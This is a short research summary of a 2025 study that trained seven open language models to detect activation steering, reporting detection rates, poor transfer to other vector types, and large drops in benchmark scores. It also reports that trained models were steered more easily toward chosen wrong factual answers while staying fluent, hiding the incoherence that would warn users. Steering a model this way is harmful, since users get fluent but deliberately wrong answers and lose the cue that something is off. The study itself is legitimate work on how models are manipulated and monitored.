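In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to detect steering. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of added concepts. Afterwards, the best model detected 95.5%, with no false alarms on unsteered text. But the models learned to recognise one type of vector, and on Gemma 2 9B, detection fell below 10% for vectors built by some other methods.

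As a side effect, the training also lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1% and its school mathematics score from 82.8% to 13.0%. The researchers then steered five of the models toward specific wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave those answers more often after the training than before it, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, which would have warned a user. The trained models stayed fluent, and their fluent answers were disproportionately the wrong ones the vector pushed them toward.
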